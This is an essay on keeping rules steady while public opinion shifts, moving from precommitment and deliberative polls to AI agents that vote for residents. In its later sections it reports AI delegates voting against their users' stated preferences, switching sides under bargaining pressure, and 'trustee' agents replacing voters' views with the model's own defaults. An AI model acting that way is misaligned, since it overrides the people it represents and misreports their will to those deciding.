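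Oregonians' opinion of the rule seems to have changed, though the poll and the vote involved different groups of people. It is less clear whether their underlying wants changed. Many who voted for Measure 110 to get more people into treatment may still have wanted that in 2023 but concluded that the measure wasn't the way to achieve it. Others may have come to care more about public drug use than about keeping users out of court. The first change is a reason to try another way of getting people into treatment, while the second alters what the rule should achieve.

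The town could distinguish these more easily by asking two questions each time: "Is the centre too noisy?" and "Do you support the traffic ban?" If complaints stay high while support for the ban falls, residents probably doubt the ban works or think it costs too much. If complaints fall too, either the centre has become quieter or people have stopped minding the noise, and the council can check which with a sound meter.

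## How can rules stay steady while opinion moves?

The town can keep asking residents what they want without reopening the road on every bad day, if it makes the rule slower to change than their answers. Constitutions and parliaments offer several ways to do this, and each deals with a different kind of instability.

| Device | In the town | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | A council elected every few years sets the rule | Noise and moods between elections | A mood in election week |
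| Second chamber | Two bodies elected at different times must agree | A common shock that hits one election | Mistakes that both bodies share |
| Delay | A repeal takes effect months later, and residents can call it off | Anger, panic and other brief shocks | Urgent changes have to wait |
| Repeated votes | Repeal needs a majority twice | Common shocks that fade between votes | Real changes of opinion take longer |
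| Supermajority | Repeal needs 55 percent | Noise and shocks in close votes | Narrow majorities lose even when they are real |
| Entrenched rights | No ordinary vote can remove disabled drivers' access | A majority's wish to burden a minority, even if it lasts | Somebody has to interpret the right |
| Sunset clause | The ban lapses after some years unless residents renew it | Lasting preference change that nobody has acted on | A shock at the renewal vote |

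None of these devices corrects an error that goes in the same direction every time. If the ban's supporters answer less consistently than its opponents, a real majority can show up as 44 percent in poll after poll, and a second vote will repeat the mistake. A skewed question has the same effect.

### Representatives and second chambers

The simplest way to slow changes to the rules is to let residents choose representatives instead of the rules themselves. In his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* in 1774, Edmund Burke told the voters who had just elected him that their wishes should carry great weight with him, but that he also owed them his judgment and would not sacrifice it to their opinion. In one of the speech's most famous passages (Bristol Ideas, 2022), he called Parliament "a deliberative assembly of one nation", which ought to follow the general good and not local prejudices.

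A councillor who agreed with Burke could keep the traffic ban through a wet November because she expected people to be glad of it in spring. Voters could still remove her at the next election. Burke went against his constituents on some issues, and by 1780 he had annoyed them so much that he withdrew from the poll. He then accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, and held it until he retired in 1794. The safe seat gave him more independence from voters than most towns would want a representative to have.

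This improves on the daily poll only if the councillor has good judgment and is free to use it. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that party discipline gives representatives little chance to decide on the merits, and that they usually care more about winning the next election than the argument.

*Federalist 63*, published in March 1788, defends a second chamber with long terms for two reasons. One is that some policies need years of connected measures, and a body that changes constantly can't be held to account for them. The other is that a senate may sometimes be necessary to protect the people against "their own temporary errors and delusions". The senate's resistance is meant to be temporary, since the essay argues that the community's "cool and deliberate sense" will win in the end.

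The US Senate also staggers its elections, with about a third of the seats up every two years. Suppose the town council has 30 members, 18 for the ban and 12 against, and after an angry week the ban's supporters lose a fifth of the seats up for election. If every seat is up, they lose six and the council repeals the ban by 18 to 12. If only ten seats are up each year, they lose two and keep a majority of 16 to 14. If the anger lasts, they lose two more the next year and the council repeals the ban by 16 to 14. Staggered elections therefore give the town a year to find out whether the anger will last before the council repeals the ban.

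### Voting twice

The town can get a similar delay without a council. In the earlier example of a common shock, 52 percent of residents really wanted the ban, but each day's mood shifted the result enough for the ban to lose 23 percent of polls. (This matches Jenke and King's figure for people who switch answers only by coincidence.) Assume for now that the mood at one poll is unrelated to the mood at the next.

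If the rule follows every poll, it changes whenever two polls in a row disagree:

0.77 × 0.23 + 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.35

So the road opens or closes after 35 percent of polls, although nobody's settled preference has moved.

Now suppose that the rule changes only after two successive votes against it. Shocks would have to swing both votes to repeal a ban that most people want, and the chance of that in any given pair of votes is 0.23 × 0.23, or about 5 percent. But the requirement also makes it harder for a real change of opinion to change the rule. If 52 percent of residents come to want the road open, a single vote will reflect that 77 percent of the time, while two votes in a row will both reflect it only 0.77 × 0.77, or 59 percent of the time.

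Residents can try again after a failure, so the average wait matters more than the first attempt. If an outcome has probability p in each poll, it takes (1 + p)/p² polls on average to get it twice in a row. That gives the following comparison:

| | Rule follows every poll | Rule changes after two successive votes |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before a shock repeals a popular ban | 4.3 polls | 23 polls |
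| Average wait for a real change of opinion to take effect | 1.3 polls | 3 polls |
| Share of polls that change the rule when opinion hasn't moved | 35% | 8% |
| Share of the time the town has the rule most people want, if opinion hasn't moved | 77% | 89% |

If votes were held every six months and repeal required two in a row, a shock would repeal a popular ban about once in twelve years, compared with about once in two years if one vote were enough. A real change of opinion would take a year and a half to repeal it, compared with eight months. That seems a good trade-off for a rule that people plan around. Adopting the ban should also require two votes in a row, since otherwise one lucky vote could bring in a ban that takes two to remove.

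All of this depends on voters' moods at the two votes being independent. If the town votes on Monday and again on Tuesday of the same rainy week, the second result is likely to be wrong whenever the first is. If that happens 80 percent of the time, the chance of a wrongful repeal is 0.23 × 0.80, or 18 percent, so the second vote reduces the risk only slightly. The votes need to be far enough apart for the weather and the headlines to change. In the Texas study that Bartels described, the effect of television advertising vanished within two days, but a recession can sour people's mood for a year or more. Voters might be equally gloomy every November, so it would be better to hold one of the votes in spring. Spacing doesn't help if somebody can repeat the shock, such as a haulage firm that buys advertisements before both votes. And if the votes are several years apart, many people will have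 changed their minds for good reasons.

Nevada requires voters to approve a citizen-proposed amendment to the state constitution at two successive general elections. In 2022 about 53 percent voted for an amendment to introduce open primaries and ranked-choice voting, and in 2024 about 53 percent voted against it. The second vote stopped the change, but it doesn't show whether either result was a fluke. The campaigns were different, and so were many of the voters, because 2024 was a presidential election year.

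Requiring a supermajority makes wrongful repeal even rarer. If repeal needs 55 percent of a single vote, recorded support for the ban would have to fall from its average of 51.5 percent to below 45 percent. With the same moods, that would happen in about one poll in 1,700. But if 54 percent of residents really came to want the road open, noise would reduce their recorded share to about 53 percent, and they would win only 15 percent of polls. The requirement also favours whichever rule came first. If the road had been open when the town adopted the requirement, the 52 percent who want the ban would win only about one poll in 25. That bias might be acceptable for an irreversible decision, such as demolishing the old market hall, but it is hard to justify for bollards that can be removed.

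### Ulysses and the mast

A town that adopts any of these devices lets its past decisions restrict its present ones. Defenders of constitutions often justify this by comparing a society to Ulysses. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them not to release him however much he begs.

In his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Jon Elster made the story a standard example of precommitment, which means restricting one's own later choices. In *Ulysses Revisited*, he explains that people do this to protect themselves from passion, changes in their preferences and inconsistency over time. They may remove an option, make it more expensive or delay access to it. The comparison with states is much older. *Ulysses Unbound*, a later chapter of the same work, quotes Spinoza on the Persians, who worshipped their kings as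 gods but did not let them repeal established laws.

Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, explains why the ropes don't make Ulysses any less free. He is calm when he gives the order to be tied up and knows that he won't be calm later, so the ropes keep a brief madness from overriding his lasting aims. He also doesn't hand control to anyone else, because the crew only carry out his exact instructions.

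Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have so much power over people alive today. Part of his answer, as Kis explains it, is that a group can't decide anything together until it has settled on a procedure, and it can't reach a decision if that procedure is always open to challenge. If the losers of each traffic vote could demand a different voting system, the town would have no rule at all. This is a good reason to make voting procedures hard to change, but it doesn't justify locking in the ban itself.

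### Can a people bind itself?

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote that a people may want what some man wants today but can't commit to wanting whatever he will want tomorrow, because it is absurd for a will to bind itself for the future. By this reasoning, a majority that no longer wanted a rule requiring two votes could abolish it with one.

Rousseau may be right that the will can't bind itself, but people can still be prevented from acting on what they want. Ulysses wanted to swim to the Sirens as soon as he heard them, but the ropes held him back. In the same way, residents can want the road reopened in November and still have to wait until May for the second vote. Rousseau's argument does show that the wait needs some justification beyond the fact that an earlier majority wanted it.

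In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson objected that one generation has no right to bind another, because the earth belongs to the living and the dead have neither powers nor rights over it. According to a course on Coursera, he therefore proposed rewriting all laws, and even constitutions, every nineteen years, which he took to be the length of a generation. He argued that the power to repeal old laws was not enough, because factions, corruption and unequal representation can stop a majority from using it.

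Madison thought the plan wildly impractical. He also objected on principle. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes his argument that the living inherit improvements made by the dead, and that these come with obligations. If an earlier council borrowed money to build a tram line, residents who ride it today can't fairly refuse to repay the loan just because they never voted for it.

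Jefferson's worry arises sooner in a town than in a nation. If 5 percent of residents leave or die each year and newcomers replace them, then after 14 years most of the people living under the ban will have had no vote on it. A sunset clause addresses this by ending the ban after, say, ten years unless residents renew it. Supporters must then win a vote to keep the rule, whereas a repeated vote requires opponents to win twice to change it. The town could combine the two methods by voting twelve months and six months before the expiry date and letting the ban lapse only if it loses both votes. Without the second vote, a bad mood on renewal day would have a 23 percent chance of ending a popular rule.

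Waldron (1998), in *Precommitment and Disagreement*, took up a different weakness in the story. Waldron is a legal philosopher who objects to judges striking down laws passed by elected legislatures. In Kis's summary of his main arguments, panics and temptations are brief, so a delay is enough to deal with them and the majority can keep the final decision. He also argues that most political conflict isn't madness. When a later majority disagrees with the people who wrote a constitution, both may be calm and sincere, and nothing makes the earlier view the community's real one. Judges, in his view, also lack the precise orders the crew had, so they have to decide for themselves what an abstract right requires.

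Kis accepts both differences from the story but thinks the case for precommitment still holds. Even when nobody is irrational, one procedure may reach correct decisions more often than another, which gives people a reason to bind themselves to the better one. He adds that Waldron's arguments would also count against elected representatives, whom Waldron supports, because they too disagree with many citizens and use their own judgment.

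The two-vote rule fits Kis's description well. The calculation doesn't assume that anyone is mad, and the town has the rule most people want 89 percent of the time instead of 77. Waldron would have little reason to object, since the majority still gets its way after a delay. Kis and Waldron would disagree about whether a court should have the power to cancel the result.

Elster himself came to doubt the comparison. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits the change to the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that people in politics want "only to bind others" and never themselves. Elster calls this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. He notes that Ulysses not only tied himself to the mast but also put wax in the rowers' ears. Elster also warns that treating a group as one large individual can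 be very misleading.

The town can test the comparison by asking who ends up bound. Suppose 52 percent of residents vote for the ban and then, by the same margin, require a two-thirds vote to repeal it. They give up almost nothing, because they already have the rule they want. Their opponents, and everyone who moves in later, could reach 65 percent and still lose, which is the kind of binding Seip described. Requiring every traffic rule to win two votes, whichever side it favours, is closer to what Ulysses did, especially if residents adopt the requirement before they know what the next dispute will be about. A sensible safeguard would forbid any majority from setting a repeal threshold higher than its own share of the vote.

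Even then, a town has no obvious equivalent of the calm Ulysses. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The answer is easy in the story because one of the two would drown. Choosing between a town's January and November residents in a dispute about a road is harder, because neither group expects its choice to be fatal.

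Entrenched rights therefore need a defence that doesn't depend on voters being temporarily irrational. Suppose a large majority wants to end disabled drivers' access to the centre, and keeps wanting this for twenty years. Delays and repeated votes wouldn't prevent it. Kis offers a better reason to protect the exemption: a community governs itself only if its laws treat every member with equal concern and respect, and people who suffer systematic discrimination are only subject to the rule of others. The town's earlier vote for the exemption isn't a sufficient defence. In *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, González-Ricoy (2013) reports Waldron's objection that a democratic vote can't make a policy democratic, since people could also vote for undemocratic policies. González-Ricoy defends precommitment against this objection, but the case for the exemption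 is stronger if it rests on what the exemption protects.

### A weekend of discussion in Dallas

Delay gives people time to think about a question, but they may not use it. The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polls to get people to consider the question. A random sample of the public answers a survey, reads briefing material with arguments on both sides, discusses the question in small groups with a moderator, and questions experts who disagree with each other. Participants then take the survey again. They don't have to reach agreement, and their answers are confidential.

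The experiment called America in One Room brought 523 registered voters to a Dallas hotel for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without the briefings or the discussions. Of the 47 proposals, 26 sharply divided Republicans and Democrats at the start, and Fishkin and colleagues found that on 19 of these the parties moved significantly closer together or ended up on the same side. Some of the shifts in support were very large:

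| Proposal | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Give every child a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

The control group hardly changed, so the news that month doesn't explain these results.

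Ten months later, most of the change in opinion had disappeared. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) scored answers to the 26 divisive questions from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but was back up to 4.01 by July 2020. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell back to 4.34. Across all five subjects, about a third of the shift remained, and even that seemed to disappear when participants were compared with the control group.

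Voting intentions followed a different pattern. In October 2020, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, while the control group favoured him by 3.8. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely, learned more about politics and became more confident in their own opinions. But part of the gap must have another cause, because the participants were somewhat more liberal than the control group before they reached Dallas. The researchers tried to allow for this by predicting each person's vote from their earlier answers. Participants with moderately liberal views still leaned towards Biden more than predicted, so the weekend may well have had some effect, though a smaller one than the gap between the two groups suggests.

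Fishkin and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter for consultation if participants later return to their old opinions. Consultation aims to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh, and afterwards they naturally forget some of the arguments and go back to their usual friends and news. This is reasonable if the town wants advice, but less reassuring if it wants a rule that residents will still accept next year, because the rule will apply to people who have mostly gone back to their old views, including those who took part. The town could reduce this problem by publishing the participants' reasons and reminding everyone of them before each vote.

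### Does deliberation create the opinion it reports?

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, in *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*, presented a later poll as a way to learn what Americans would "really think" under good conditions. A sceptic can answer that there was no such opinion to find, because participants formed their views in response to proposals, briefings and experts that the organisers chose. Bartels's complaint that each wording of a survey question brings different considerations to mind would then apply to the poll's entire weekend of deliberation.

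The organisers took precautions against this. Advisers with opposing views checked the briefings, and more than 90 percent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. Nobody voted by show of hands, which limited pressure to conform. Opinion moved left on four subjects and right on the economy, so a simple political slant in the materials is unlikely to explain all the shifts.

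Other evidence is harder to interpret. Fishkin and colleagues cite studies in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all, which suggests that discussion causes most of the change. Discussion may make people weigh arguments they had avoided, but it may also change their minds through sympathy for other participants. In Dallas, many participants had relatives or acquaintances who were undocumented and brought their experiences into the discussion, and support for making undocumented immigrants leave fell sharply. Somebody who had never met an undocumented immigrant may have learned something important. But a critic could say that people who lose work to new arrivals deserved as much attention, and the survey results can't show how much each story should count.

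Fishkin and colleagues partly accept the objection, since they describe their aim as helping to form the public's will as well as to clarify it. But helping people form an opinion is different from manipulating them, and something shapes every opinion. To check for manipulation, the town could test whether the result depends on who runs the event. It could hold two deliberative polls on the traffic ban, one run by organisers whom supporters chose and the other by organisers whom opponents chose. If both samples moved the same way, the briefings probably didn't cause the shift. If they moved in opposite directions, the council would know not to present either result as what residents really think.

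Even a perfect deliberative poll couldn't decide a close question by itself, because with about 500 participants, random sampling can shift the result by around four points in either direction, more than the ban's lead. The poll would be more useful before the first of the two votes, when residents could read which arguments had changed participants' minds and decide whether they found them convincing. Fishkin and colleagues have also tested automated moderation, in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, as a way to let far more people join the discussion themselves.

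## Can an AI agent represent someone whose views shift?

Even with an automated moderator, few residents will spend a weekend on a deliberative poll for every council decision. With an AI delegate, Ruth would instead talk to a software agent once, and it would then vote for her on parking, bus routes and the traffic ban. But Ruth opposed the ban in January, supported it in June and opposed it again one evening in November, so the agent's vote on the ban could depend on when they talked.

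### How an AI delegate is built

Developers first collect evidence of a person's views from an interview or from the person's past choices. They can store this evidence as a written profile, which a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) reads each time a vote comes up. Or they can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of people's choices. The model then reads a new proposal and predicts the person's answer. Software uses an aggregation rule to combine the predictions, sometimes after the agents argue and bargain.

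*Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) describes building AI agents to represent voters, with a class of thirty Stanford undergraduates. Before class, each student voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing what the votes were for. In class, the students explained their voting philosophy to Claude, Anthropic's language model. Software saved each student's answers in a file, which a small version of Claude read before voting on the same ten proposals.

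On average, the agents matched 62 percent of the students' votes, compared with the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. Two agents matched all ten votes. One belonged to a student who noticed after about twenty questions that Claude kept returning to subjects she had already covered, and asked it for ten questions she would find really hard. The other belonged to a student who answered only a handful of questions but told Claude to argue with him.

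The two perfect scores could still be luck. Hall and colleagues put the odds of getting them at about 1 in 4,600 if the agents had been tossing coins, but that is too easy a test because the agents did better than chance on average. If thirty agents were each right 62 percent of the time, at least two would get perfect scores about 3 percent of the time. The two students' methods are still worth trying again, as Hall and colleagues say.

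### Why 62 percent is hard to read

The students voted on the proposals only once, so nobody knows how often they would have matched themselves. Suppose a student gives their usual answer with probability p, and the agent identifies that usual answer with probability q. They agree if the agent is right and the student answers as usual, or if the agent is wrong and the student slips:

agreement = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

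An agent can match a person's answers more often than the person's own answers match each other. If the student gives their usual answer with probability p = 0.87, which fits the instability in Jenke and King's surveys, an agent that always gives that answer will match the student 87 percent of the time. It can't do better on average, because it can't predict the slips. Two of the student's own answers would match only 77 percent of the time (0.87² + 0.13²), because either could be a slip.

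If students give their usual answer 87 percent of the time, agreement of 62 percent implies that the agents predict that usual answer about 66 percent of the time. Noise in the students' answers therefore accounts for very little of the agents' poor performance. It could account for more if many students had no settled view of shareholder proposals, which is quite likely. If 46 percent of their answers were coin tosses and the rest never varied, the highest agreement an agent could expect would fall to 77 percent, and the agents would have correctly predicted about 72 percent of the settled answers. Perfect scores also depend on luck, because a student who gives their usual answer 87 percent of the time will do so on all ten questions only a quarter of the time.

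Two features of the test make the figure even harder to interpret. If most of the class voted the same way on a proposal, an agent could do better than chance by voting with the majority, without using any information about its own student. The students also voted before they talked to Claude, so if the conversation changed a student's mind, an agent that correctly recorded the new view would have been scored as wrong.

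*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people repeated their own survey answers. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and they filled in surveys that they repeated two weeks later. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, people gave the same answer again 79.5 percent of the time. Agents that had a person's interview and their answers to other questions matched their answers 72.8 percent of the time, while agents that had only demographic facts did so 60.4 percent of the time.

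The agents closed about two thirds of the gap between always picking the sample's most common answer, which matched people 59.3 percent of the time, and people's own consistency of 79.5 percent. This is a fairer summary than dividing the agents' 72.8 percent by 79.5 and calling them 92 percent as good as the person, because the same division would make the uninformed guess 75 percent as good. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset on more than 2,000 people, participants matched their own earlier answers 81.7 percent of the time across 17 tasks, which gives a similar ceiling. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that agents built from that dataset reached 71.7 percent.

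### Knowing the person or knowing the type

An agent can predict someone's vote quite well without knowing much about them as an individual. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 people used a website to make 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis by Gudiño-Rosero (2026), used these choices to test AI delegates. Its first chapter is based on a 2024 paper written with Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo.

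The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants, along with facts such as their age, education and political leaning. They then asked the models to predict the other half's choices. The best model was right 76.7 percent of the time, and three others were right about 70 percent of the time. The models were mostly more accurate than a simple rule that left-wing people choose Lula's policies and conservatives choose Bolsonaro's. They were also right 65 to 77 percent of the time when both policies came from the same candidate, where the simple rule can't make a prediction.

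This suggests that delegates could free voters from having to accept a party's whole programme. But the models had seen only demographic descriptions of the people in the test, not their choices. They had learned which policies are popular and with what kinds of people. Such a delegate would not help with Ruth's changes of mind, because her age, education and address were the same in January, June and November.

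The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5 percent of participants accounted for only about 30 percent of the variation in how often the full group chose each policy. When the researchers added one model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants, the figure rose to about 75 percent. This might help a council that can afford only a small survey.

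AI delegates can also be unstable. Gudiño-Rosero reports that swapping the order of the two policies sometimes changed a model's prediction, and that in some cases its answers were consistent less than 70 percent of the time. Without fine-tuning, the models always chose whichever policy came first, so if every resident's agent ran on such a model, whoever ordered the policies on the ballot would decide the result.

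Errors that the agents share don't cancel out in a large town. All six models in the Brazilian study predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists. Suppose 48 percent of residents want the traffic ban, and the agents correctly identify the views of 90 percent of supporters but only 75 percent of opponents. They would be right about 82 percent of residents but would wrongly report majority support, at 56 percent.

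Agents can also make people's opinions look more ideologically consistent than they are. In the study by Park and colleagues, the average correlation between people's attitudes and their political ideology was 0.26. It was 0.38 for agents given interviews and surveys, and 0.57 for agents given only demographics. An AI delegate is likely to misrepresent people whose views don't fit their ideology, such as a conservative who wants fewer cars or a left-winger who wants more.

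### Bargaining for somebody else

When agents negotiate, they also need to know how much the people they represent care. In a later class, Hall and colleagues put the students' agents in a simulated legislature. Each agent had 100 tokens to buy votes with on three divisive shareholder proposals. The students could watch but not intervene, and software enforced every deal.

One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least, then spent the tokens on the other two, as he would have wanted. Another voted against all of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. A third switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. That student suspected she had told the agent her position but hadn't given it enough to defend that position under pressure. Many agents wasted tokens bribing others that already agreed with them.

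The tokens had no value outside the game, so we may not learn much from the poor bargaining about agents with real money or power at stake. But how strongly people feel would still be hard to record, and it can change even when their vote doesn't. Ruth might have opposed the ban mildly in January and furiously in November. An agent with a record of only her "no" would have no basis for deciding whether to accept the ban in exchange for a new bus stop.

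Giving everyone an agent doesn't give everyone equal influence either. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes 5,947 discussions in which agents for simulated people divided a budget among four priorities. An agent moved the final budget closer to its person's wishes if it was told to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific figures. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 instead of one of the other four models. Ruth could lose influence by asking her agent to be polite or by choosing a different company's model.

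The researchers then recruited 746 Americans, who each tried three ways of setting a budget for AI safety. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in such a discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. People rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for speaking themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

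Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly. That figure comes from one questionnaire. Agents closed a little over half of the gap on the ten-point scale, and about 40 percent on ratings that people gave during each process. Agents did better on fairness, closing 82 percent of the gap, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. But even the "direct" discussion involved no other humans. When the researchers asked people to compare agents with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly.

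### Agents that nobody corrects

Earlier systems used AI to help people deliberate without replacing them. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. Participants write their opinions, the system drafts statements that the group might accept, and it revises the drafts using the participants' criticism. In a large British study, people tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators. But participants still had to read, write and come back for the next round, which limits how many discussions anyone can join.

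*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents join discussions on people's behalf. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of their views. The agent looks for open discussions at intervals the user chooses, joins those it judges it knows enough about, and writes an opinion in the user's name. Agents can also propose joint statements, and every agent ranks all the proposals. The website picks a winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares options in pairs and can choose a winner even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

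Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions and rankings at any time, and the website then recalculates the result, so the group's decision can in principle follow every change of mind. However, only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the website's own agents ever revised one, even though the website emailed users something to check each week.

The opinions suggest that the other users were not happy with what their agents had written. Low and colleagues measured how similar opinions in the same discussion were, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from interviews,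 but it suggests that the agents often filled gaps with what the language model tends to write.

AI agents that represent residents could mislead a council that worries about unstable opinion, because ten thousand of them would give steady answers and agree with each other more than the residents do. Few residents would log in to object.

### Copying Ruth or judging for her

Developers could avoid following every mood by building an agent that considers Ruth's long-term interests. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two approaches, using the old distinction between representatives who follow their voters' opinions and those who, like Burke, use their own judgment. They invented 100 American voters and asked four language models to vote for them. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how each result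 would affect the person in the short and long term, and one version of the method combined the scores like this:

score = a × short-term score + (1 − a) × long-term score

Suppose a model scores the traffic ban for Ruth at 40 in the short term and 75 in the long term, and the open road at 65 and 50. The open road wins by 62 to 47 if a, the weight on the short term, is 0.8, but the ban wins by 68 to 53 if a is 0.2. The agent's vote would then stay the same through Ruth's bad evening in November, but the model would have supplied all four scores, and a developer would have chosen a.

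The study shows that such an agent's steadiness can come from expert consensus or from the model's own default answers. On issues where experts broadly agree, such as cutting carbon emissions, trustees moved towards the experts' position. On contested issues, they moved towards the default, the answer the model gave when it had no voter to represent. For one model, GPT-4o, agreement with that default rose from 63 percent for delegates to 83 percent for trustees with a long-term outlook. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent.

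The change was largest for voters whose views differed from the models' defaults. On contested issues, agents representing Republican profiles matched the default 19 percent of the time as delegates and nearly 62 percent as trustees. For Democratic profiles, the figure fell from 92 to 86 percent. The voters were invented, so nobody could ask them whether the trustees had served them well, and newer models may behave differently. But a Republican whose agent voted this way would have good reason to think that the software had replaced their views instead of working out what those views implied.

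### When to ask again

An agent that copies Ruth's views has to keep its record of them up to date. If p, the chance that she gives her usual answer on a given day, is 0.87, an agent that stores a single answer will match her next one 77 percent of the time. If it asks her on five separate days and stores the majority answer, it will match her 86 percent of the time, close to the maximum of 87 percent.

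If Ruth changes her mind for good, however, her old answers no longer show what she wants. After an unexpected answer, the agent could instead ask again a few weeks later and change its record only if she repeats it. She gives a stray answer 13 percent of the time, but if her slips are independent, she will give two in a row only 1.7 percent of the time. If she has really changed her mind, her first two answers will both reflect the change 76 percent of the time. This is the two-vote rule applied to one person, and it has the same weakness if a bad mood lasts until the second question.

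The agent shouldn't rely on Ruth to report the change herself, since so few users of Habermolt revised anything. It should ask her before an important vote and some months after a new rule takes effect. If support for the ban rises from 52 to 60 percent as residents get used to the quiet, agents that interviewed them beforehand will still report 52 percent. Adding more agents won't correct this, because their records are all out of date in the same direction.

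When Ruth does edit her agent's opinion, she may be correcting a mistake or she may have changed her mind. Low and colleagues point out that Habermolt can't distinguish between the two, and they suggest asking the user. If the agent had Ruth's opinion wrong, her earlier votes may have been wrong too, and the town might need to recount a close result. If she changed her mind, the earlier votes were right when the agent cast them. At present, Habermolt leaves the agent's opinions in past discussions unchanged, even after a user corrects the agent's memory.

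An agent could save Ruth the trouble of answering by watching what she does. It might notice in November that she has started driving again and conclude that she opposes the ban. But she may be driving because the bus has stopped running, and would still like a quiet street. Predicting what people say can also be quite different from predicting what they do. In the study by Park and colleagues, interviews and surveys made agents better at predicting people's attitudes but no better at predicting how they would share real money in economic games. If Ruth's behaviour changes, the agent should ask her about it rather than change her vote.

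The questions themselves may affect her views. One Stanford student asked Claude how it would vote on questions he hadn't answered yet, and it replied with a principle about transparency that he had never stated but thought exactly right. Claude may have inferred something he already believed, or he may have adopted the principle because it sounded attractive. Hall and colleagues noticed both possibilities, and said that on issues where they were unsure, it sometimes felt like "letting Claude do the thinking for us". If the agent then votes on the view it suggested, that is a small case of induced change.

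The town could test for this by randomly assigning residents to one of two interviewers, built on different models or starting with different questions. If the two groups' agents differed in their votes by more than chance would explain, the interviewers would be influencing the result. A public list of standard questions would reduce the risk, though it would rule out the tailored questions that seemed to help one of the two students with perfect scores.

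### What people lose by sending an agent

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, object that AI representatives treat people's preferences as static. They accept that asking people again could fix this, but their deeper objection is that a person who sends an agent loses the chance to change their mind by meeting people who disagree. At a public meeting, Ruth might hear from a man whose street now takes the diverted traffic, and come to want a different rule. Her agent could summarise his complaint, but Lazar and Manuali think that seeing the matter from his side, and moving towards his view as a result, is valuable in itself.

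According to an essay on AI and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute, people usually form political preferences in families, parties, churches and other lasting groups rather than by introspection. The essay is about AI in general, but its argument also applies to delegates. One of its examples is the debate over how the United States should allocate kidneys. Doctors, scientists, patients and donor families argued for a decade before they reached a rough compromise that most of them could accept. If each had sent an agent with a record of their views from the first year, the agents might have found an average of those views, but the people would not have developed the shared understanding that made the compromise acceptable.

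Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that the way a decision is set up shapes what people say they want, so there is no single will of the people for software to discover. AI summaries of opinion can still help people see where they agree and what divides them. Revel and Pénigaud compare these summaries to a compass that shows possible directions, and warn against using them to make binding decisions.

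Defenders reply that most people can't take part in most decisions, however valuable taking part would be. Anthis and colleagues suggest using agents in discussions that people have no time to join, that need technical training or that involve confidential information. They want agents to extend human participation, not replace it. Lazar and Manuali concede that politicians often represent voters badly and that agents could probably be more faithful. They think the experiment is worth running, though they doubt it will serve democracy well.

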